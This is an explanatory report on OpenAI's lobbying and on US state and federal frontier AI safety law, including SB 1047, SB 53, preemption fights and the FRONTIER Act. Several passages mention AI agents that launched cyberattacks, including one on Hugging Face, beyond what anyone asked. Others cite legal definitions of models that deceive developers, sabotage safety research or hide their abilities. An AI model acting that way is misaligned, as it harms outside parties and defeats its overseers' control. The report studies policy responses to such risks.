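It is hard to credit the veto to OpenAI's letter, because many politicians, start-ups and investors also opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to reject it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it ill-informed. The investment firm Y Combinator argued, in a letter signed by more than 100 start-ups, that responsibility for misuse should lie with those who abuse AI tools. OpenAI and other technology companies had also hired lobbyists to work on the bill, according to state filings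 cited by Bloomberg.

The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called Newsom's veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had named a group of experts to advise him, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and had signed a narrower bill on AI threats to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024). The experts' report in June 2025 led to SB 53, a law that relies mainly on disclosure.

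### The return of the vetoed ideas

On 18 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the attacks by their AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules within two months. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited "inaction by Congress". He asked the agencies to consider four changes to state law:

- placing independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories;
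- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" that outsiders regularly check;
- making companies report incidents in which they lose control of a model.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that the bill Newsom vetoed had included both outside checks and a way to shut models down. Wiener said he was glad that the framework he "laid out in 2024" was still guiding policy.

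The change on incidents responds to a weakness in SB 53, which requires companies to report critical incidents only when they involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 1047 might have required a report on the July attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours, because the agents were doing things no one had asked them to do. OpenAI could still have argued that hacking a website that hosts AI models did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

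Newsom announced the agencies' recommendations on 18 November, and some go well beyond the vetoed bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a shutdown, but the attorney general would have needed a court order to force one. Under the recommendations, the state could order one directly if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

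The recommendations also address a flaw in Wiener's proposed audits, which would have let each developer choose its own auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report suggests licensing auditors and considering whether state officials should assign them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom SB 1047 had included.

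The newest proposal concerns AI systems that design their own successors. In 2024 Wiener asked only that a developer's protocol address the possibility that one model could help create another dangerous one. The state would now set baseline standards for all AI companies and have the power to cap such work, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

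In the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, but without the penalties that SB 1047 would have given him. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature passes them, and lawmakers could propose new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly with lawmakers to put incident reporting and "real shutdown authority into law".

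## Has OpenAI asked Congress to override state AI laws?

Yes, since March 2025 OpenAI has said in writing that federal law should displace state rules, but only those on the safety of frontier models. In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, it had argued that Washington should handle the subject. Seven months later it asked for protection from any state that tried again to regulate it. In return, it offered voluntary cooperation in 2025 and, by June 2026, mandatory audits, incident reports and penalties.

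### Ceilings, floors and empty preemption

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also write a preemption clause that specifies which state rules to displace and which to keep. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), courts then consider the federal law's wording and purpose, and whether the state's requirements conflict with it.

A clause of this kind can set a ceiling or a floor for state laws. If Congress required a yearly safety audit as a ceiling, Illinois could not require two audits a year. If the audit were a floor, Illinois could require two but could not excuse a company from the federal one.

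The effect of a ceiling depends on the federal rule that comes with it. A strict federal audit would protect people in the many states that have no audit law, but it would also prevent the few states that want stricter audits from requiring them. Congress can also bar state rules without passing any of its own. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, said that a ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

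### Relief in exchange for voluntary access, 2025

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public for advice on a national AI plan. OpenAI (2025) responded on 13 March with a submission signed by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. The submission's first proposal was titled "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate".

OpenAI wanted the Commerce Department to run a partnership with AI companies, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute. Companies would join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about their models, and the companies would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier route to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. The only state measure OpenAI named was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

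Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) described the proposal as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models. The deal favored OpenAI, which had agreed seven months earlier to give the institute access to its major models, so the government would have gained little that it hadn't already been promised.

OpenAI justified the request partly by citing the 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed so far that year. About 12% of state AI bills in 2025 became law (131 of 1,134), according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that favours preemption, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The scope of OpenAI's request was also unclear, because it wrote at one point of relief from all 781 bills and later specified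 only the rules on frontier models. OpenAI's other argument was that state rules could burden only American companies in the race with China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that preemption "will require an act of Congress". Nine months later, Trump tried to preempt state AI laws without going through Congress.

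Altman took the same line before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, favouring one light-touch federal approach. When the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked about a ten-year period without comprehensive state AI rules, Altman said he wasn't sure what that meant and did not commit to it. Two years earlier he had asked senators for a licensing agency, a more interventionist approach.

### Binding rules first, 2026

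In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its 2 June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI asks Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety risks once a "comprehensive federal framework" for those risks is in place. OpenAI's policy agenda made the same request a day later. OpenAI calls its proposed route to a federal framework reverse federalism, meaning that states pass matching laws and Congress then turns them into a national standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* noted that the blueprint came out a day after the White House issued an executive order on frontier models and in the week that Altman met congressional leaders.

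| | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies would do | Share information with the government if they chose to | Publish safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents, secure model weights, protect whistleblowers |
| Government testing | Optional | Required before release for the most capable models, once CAISI can do it; no power to block a release |
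| Legal exposure | Liability protections for companies that took part | Enforceable consequences, and no "blanket safe harbors" |
| State laws to displace | Rules on frontier model security, such as SB 1047 | Laws on the same frontier safety risks as the federal framework |
| State laws to build on | None | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 |

So OpenAI moved from seeking preemption in return for voluntary help to seeking it in return for binding rules. Under the later proposal, states could still legislate on other matters, such as child safety, electricity and AI education, but could not add to the federal rules on frontier safety.

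The change is a real concession on paper, but OpenAI gave up less than it would have in 2025. By June 2026, California and New York had passed frontier safety laws and Illinois was following, so OpenAI could no longer expect to avoid all rules if Congress did nothing.

OpenAI wants mandatory government testing to start only after CAISI has built up enough staff and expertise, and it proposes adding the centre's duties step by step. It does not say whether "in place" means that state laws would lapse when Congress passes the act or only once that work is finished. The gap between those dates could be long, because CAISI is still small and short of leadership. OpenAI also wants a statutory deadline for each test. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

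*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, reproduces a comment that OpenAI also left unclear what should happen if a test suggests a model is too dangerous to release. Under the blueprint, CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would decide on its response and publish it.

### From the moratorium to the FTC

The federal government's own attempts at preemption mostly included much less than this in return. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The provision would have taken funding from states that enforced AI rules, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). OpenAI had publicly supported the goal of a single national approach, but it did not endorse a ten-year ban in its March submission or in Altman's testimony. The moratorium would also have given companies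 relief from state laws without even the voluntary access OpenAI had offered.

House Republicans tried again that November and were considering using the annual defence bill to do it, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

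Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. OpenAI's March 2025 footnote supports Butler's legal argument.

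On 20 March 2026, the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the framework as opposing any new federal body to regulate AI and preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion".

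On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal scheme, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. Preemption is implied when a court finds a conflict even though Congress wrote no preemption clause. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a milder law based on notices to consumers, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

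OpenAI neither backed nor opposed these three measures in its main policy papers of that summer. In the blueprint, it praised the White House order of June 2026 on frontier models but did not mention Order 14365 or the March framework. Two weeks after the FTC vote, Lehane surveyed federal action without mentioning the FTC. OpenAI may have said more to officials in private.

OpenAI's written position conflicts with the administration's. Under Order 14365, the government attacks state laws first and hopes for a federal standard later. OpenAI wants the standard first and wants to base it on three of the state laws. It also wants CAISI to become a permanent institution with legal powers, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's dislike of new regulators. If OpenAI cared about the order of these steps, it could have objected when Trump reversed them. It did not object in these papers,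 which makes its condition that the framework be "comprehensive" look weaker.

### The draft act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have barred state laws on how developers build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. It would have blocked a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have faced outside audits twice a year.

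The draft's preemption clause drew an unusual mix of opponents. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised it, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the clause in court to have state measures struck down.

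OpenAI was more supportive. On 15 July, Lehane (2026) called the work "a productive step forward" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and said many of its provisions were "worthy of support". He did not single out the preemption clause.

The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills, and introduced the part on frontier safety on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those that spend the most. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three main duties that would reach a company like OpenAI:

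- a published safety framework and a yearly audit of whether the company follows it;
- continuous review by a licensed outside body, with access to unredacted records;
- reports on critical safety incidents, and on catastrophic risk from models the company uses internally.

Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill also goes beyond OpenAI's blueprint by letting the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI wanted the government's testers to have no power to block a release. An emergency order differs from a routine approval, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one, but it would still take the final decision away from the company.

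In September OpenAI backed the bill's outside audits without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for partly supporting a bill with penalties this large. But the blueprint had already asked for yearly audits, so backing them was not a new concession, and the bill still contained the ceiling OpenAI wanted.

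### Illinois's audit under two versions of the bill

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside auditors to verify a frontier developer's key safety disclosures. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk.

SB 315's audit falls within the second area. None of the bill's exceptions applies, because they cover general laws, rules for companies that merely use AI, protections for minors, and the state's own purchases. The sponsors evidently meant "new" to cover duties on top of the federal ones, since Trahan's summary lists SB 315 among the laws the clause targets, though the word could be read to protect any duty Illinois imposed before Congress acted. On the sponsors' reading, OpenAI would have to undergo the federal audit but not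 the Illinois one.

Illinois's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal audit report and could sue for the federal penalties, but the state would lose the power to require more. If its legislators decided in 2028 that auditors should also check how OpenAI uses unreleased models inside the company, they would have to persuade Congress to require it.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal act would stand, and weaker ones would give way. In the example, everything would turn on a comparison of the two audits:

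1. If Illinois's audit is weaker than the federal one or equal to it, the federal audit replaces it, and OpenAI's position is much the same as under the July bill.
2. If Illinois's audit is stricter in some respect, OpenAI has to meet the Illinois standard as well.
3. If Illinois adds the check on internal use in 2028, the new duty is valid, provided that it counts as more protective.

The federal audits are demanding enough that the switch to a floor might change little for OpenAI in Illinois at first. It matters more for future state laws. In hard cases, such as a state audit that is broader but less frequent, a judge would probably have to decide which law protects people more. That decision will depend on the wording, and Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

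Timing is also a problem, because the government would have 180 days to write the rules for outside auditors, and such rules are often late. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the July bill but asked its sponsors to make sure it did not displace state laws before their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

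### One rulebook or fifty

The practical case for a national rule is clearest where state laws contradict each other. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that small firms suffer most and may leave some states altogether. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, based on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

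These arguments apply poorly to the laws OpenAI wants to override. Frontier safety laws cover only the few companies that can afford to train the largest models, so start-ups don't need protection from differing state versions. Lehane himself wrote that California, New York and Illinois had converged on the same core elements, which weakens the fear of a patchwork. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise found that the most ambitious state bills had failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law.

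OpenAI's better argument is about federal expertise, which Kwon had made against SB 1047 and Lehane repeated. It supports federal testing for weapons knowledge, but it is a weaker reason to stop a state from requiring a company to hire an auditor or report an accident, since neither needs classified information.

One argument for state laws is that Congress has yet to pass a frontier safety law, and a federal ceiling would make the public depend on Congress to keep the rules current. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel as Schruers that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He wrote a bill in 2026 that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House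 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill closely resembled the state laws OpenAI praises, which suggests that the administration objects to more than inconsistency between states.

State officials can also investigate. On 12 June 2026, ten days after OpenAI published its blueprint, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of a group of states, asking about advertising, minors, health data and its models' tendency to flatter users. OpenAI did not ask Congress to stop such inquiries, but a loosely drafted preemption clause could let a company argue that questions about a model's behaviour are about how it built the model.

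On the evidence, a federal floor would address most of the serious concerns on both sides. It would give every American the same minimum protections and let the federal government test for weapons risks. Butler told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the courts. OpenAI's most consistent request has been for certainty, but a floor cannot guarantee that the company's duties won't grow.

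### Who holds the pen

Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's shifting positions are consistent when viewed in terms of who gets to write the rules. OpenAI opposed a California bill, praised other state laws and then called for federal laws. Its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC network that campaigns for a national framework to override state rules.

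The argument fits the record since 2024 fairly well. OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and it repeated this to the White House in 2025 and to Congress in 2026. Over the same period, its views on what the rules should require changed almost completely. A company might also reasonably expect an easier time in Washington, where there are few testers and they depend on its goodwill.

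Venue does not explain everything, however, because OpenAI cares about both the regulator and the rules. If only the venue mattered, OpenAI would have had no reason to specify that CAISI must not block releases and must finish its tests on time. Nor would it have needed to endorse yearly audits and penalties to get a federal law from an administration that wanted neither. The floor version of the FRONTIER Act separates the regulator from the rules by giving the company the national law and many of the duties it says it wants, without shielding it from stricter state laws.

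### After the midterm elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the bill in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The elections of 3 November changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Besides the floor, her new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

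H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and a Democratic House is much less likely to pass a law that overrides stricter state rules. A federal minimum standard that left those rules in place would also face obstacles, since 56 senators are four short of the number needed to end a filibuster and Trump, who has sought preemption for a year, could veto it. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within 12 months. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

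## How did OpenAI treat SB 53 and the state safety laws that followed?

OpenAI never formally opposed SB 53, the milder law that California passed a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. But in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed either of two kinds of agreement, both of which OpenAI had already signed. By July 2026 it was recommending California's law to other states and backing an Illinois law that requires more.

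### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, Wiener's second bill, drew on the report by the experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The new bill uses the same threshold for training compute as SB 1047, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final text.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

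The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must follow what it publishes. This is the most important part of the law for OpenAI because it turned voluntary safety promises into legal duties. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

Under SB 53, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include those that cause harm, as well as cases where a model deceives its developer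 to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

SB 53 omits the ban on releasing dangerous models and the requirement for a shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have imposed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch" in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for lawmakers. Wiener narrowed the bill again on 5 September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns.

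| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53 before 5 September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | Starting in 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | No revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risks from models used internally | No use beyond testing if the risk was unreasonable | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
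| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Included contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |

The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

### The letter of August 2025

On 11 August, while the bill was still before the legislature, Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf. He asked California to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

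Lehane mainly argued that the state would otherwise duplicate work. He wrote that the Code already contained requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California" and that federal testers had security expertise a state could not match. He also asked the state to exempt start-ups and smaller developers. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, the 1970 law that OpenAI blames for making housing much harder to build. He repeated OpenAI's argument from March that state rules would burden American companies in the race with China. He described OpenAI as "a non-profit" and did not mention the for-profit business that sells its products.

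If California had adopted the proposal as Lehane worded it, OpenAI would have counted as compliant before SB 53 took effect, because it had held an agreement with the federal testing institute since August 2024 and was among the first signatories of the EU Code.

- The attorney general could not have penalised OpenAI for breaking its own safety framework.
- The Office of Emergency Services would have had no right to incident reports from OpenAI. Under the EU Code such reports go to the AI Office in Brussels.
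- OpenAI's federal agreement could have replaced the law's publication duties, although the announced terms cover only access for testers and joint research.

Lehane's test was also whether a company had signed an agreement. He did not address companies that signed one and then broke it, or that withdrew from a voluntary arrangement.

He had a fair point about duplication, since a company gains nothing by writing the same safety document twice. But OpenAI later handled the overlap without an exemption, by using its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 for both the EU Code and California law.

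SB 53 lets developers follow federal rules instead of California's only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer may then follow those rules instead. The EU Code cannot qualify because it is not federal, and a CAISI agreement would not qualify merely because a company had signed it. A developer that breaks the designated federal rule also violates California law, so the provision addresses the complaint about duplication while still letting the state penalise a company that fails to report.

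### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Critics and much of the press have described OpenAI as an opponent of the bill. Kwon, its chief strategy officer, denied this in October 2025, saying that OpenAI had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder.

The legislature's records support Kwon on whether OpenAI formally opposed the bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists eight opponents as of 9 September, all business groups, and OpenAI is not among them. The Assembly committee's list two days later also leaves it out, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. OpenAI was much blunter the year before, when the subject line of its *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) ended with the word "OPPOSE". Lehane's letter to Newsom has no such label and names no bill.

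OpenAI wanted smaller developers exempted from SB 53, while three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, complained that the bill was too lenient on them. The associations argued that a small company can also build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Critics object that Lehane's letter proposed a way for OpenAI to satisfy SB 53, the main California bill on frontier safety that summer, without taking on any new duty. He wrote that states "genuinely interested in safety" should steer developers towards federal agencies, which implied that a state insisting on its own rules was not. OpenAI was also missing from both lists of supporters. Anthropic, which also would have preferred a federal law, was on the Assembly's list and told legislators that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Encode, a nonprofit that co-sponsored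 the bill, also objects to a subpoena from OpenAI. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, recounts that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, revealed after Newsom signed the bill that OpenAI had subpoenaed him. One of OpenAI's demands was for messages about SB 53.

Kwon's denial is narrowly accurate, but "harmonization" is a generous word for the proposal. Harmonising two rules normally means bringing their requirements closer together, but Lehane wanted to excuse a company that signed one from following the other. The letter therefore does badly on the effect of the changes OpenAI sought, but better on candour, because OpenAI published it the next day with a summary that spelled out the compliance proposal (OpenAI, 2025).

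The letter is poor evidence that OpenAI caused the cuts of 5 September. Lehane did not ask for lower penalties or fewer audits. His request on behalf of smaller developers is consistent with the higher revenue threshold, but others may have wanted that too. In August 2026, OpenAI cited its public support for SB 53 when it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If that support dates from before Newsom's signature, it does not appear in the legislature's lists.

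### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February and the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The group said the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

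According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said it needed the safeguards only when High cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

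The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had led the rankings for completing long tasks alone. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Calvin read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company write its own plan and change it when it likes.

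Johnston's point about the law is strong. OpenAI could have amended its framework before the release and published the new version with its reasons, which would have left its critics little to argue about. Instead, it explained the wording in a system card, asking the public to accept a reading that first appeared alongside the model that the reading excused. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might not help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements and does not mention a failure to follow the framework. The outcome would depend on what the framework required when OpenAI released the model, and a court might well accept OpenAI's reading if the text was unclear.

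No official finding has settled the matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The lawsuit Bonta filed in November 2026 is about cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. Still, under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI's signatures would have counted as compliance with SB 53, so the Midas Project could not have cited a duty under that law.

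### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and the bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision when California's legislature passed SB 53. Both bills required published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. New York's was stricter in several ways. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, protected contractors as well as employees, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike California's bill, it did not require a report on each released model.

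The finished law is closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a "common regulatory template" but differing on audits, whistleblowers and the agencies in charge. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

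In July 2026, Lehane praised New York for showing that other states could adopt California's approach. The two states' laws had converged by then, so his praise is weak evidence of what OpenAI thought of New York's stricter bill in 2025. In his letter to Newsom, written while that bill awaited Hochul's decision, Lehane objected to inconsistent state requirements in general.

### Two Illinois bills

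OpenAI supported two very different bills in Illinois in 2026. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced the first, SB 3444, on 4 February. Its main provision would have protected developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes an AI committed on its own. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a report on the model.

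Suppose a model helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon that killed 200 people, and its developer had carelessly chosen a weak test for such risks. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims' families would need to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, if the developer had written the weak test into its protocol and followed it, the families would need to prove recklessness or intent. Oddly, the bill's casualty threshold means the developer would have been easier to sue if the weapon had killed or injured 99 people instead of 200.

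SB 3444 contained a version of the August 2025 proposal. A developer with a similar safety protocol would meet the conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill was stricter than Lehane's letter because it required a protocol as well as the agreement, and the agreement had to let the government release information about its tests of published models. But the bill did not require audits or incident reports, and a developer that published nothing would lose the protection but face no penalty under the bill.

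OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill and warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach focused on reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI's strategy had changed from mostly defending against restrictive bills to actively promoting a permissive one.

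Developers have a reasonable argument for some protection from liability, because a company cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and unlimited liability for a criminal's act might keep useful systems off the market. A conditional shield might also encourage companies to publish and follow safety plans. But OpenAI already met most of the conditions in SB 3444, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the bar was "very low" and the bill unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have required a public safety and child protection plan and made developers liable for serious harm to children.

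Cunningham chaired the AI subcommittee that was considering both bills. It held hearings in April, and Cutinello covered the first in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (2026). His own bill still did not advance, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists its referral to the subcommittee on 18 February as the last action.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires the kind of outside audits that Wiener had removed from SB 53. Illinois also bars its cities from regulating AI and, like the other two states, lets developers comply by following designated rules that are substantially equivalent.

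OpenAI also backed SB 315, but its two Illinois positions are hard to reconcile. Its June blueprint rejected "blanket safe harbors", two months after it had testified for SB 3444, which protected developers from suits over the worst disasters. OpenAI could say that SB 3444 was not a blanket protection because it attached conditions, but OpenAI would have met those conditions anyway. Its support for SB 315 is better evidence of cooperation, because that bill's audits apply whether or not a developer wants anything in return.

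### Reverse federalism

On 15 July 2026 Lehane explained how reverse federalism should work. State laws would mirror one another until they amounted to a "de facto national standard", and each should include three elements:

1. a documented safety framework, with published risk assessments for frontier models;
2. reports of serious safety incidents;
3. independent audits.

Lehane accepted that legislators add other provisions to win votes, but warned that without discipline this could lead to "policy creep", in which each state's additions turn a common standard into a patchwork that regulators struggle to enforce and that diverts developers' money from safety. He dismissed other approaches as "performative or virtue signaling". He also warned against "mission creep", saying states should not manage major national security risks or "conduct highly technical reviews", which he wanted to leave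 to federal experts with access to classified systems.

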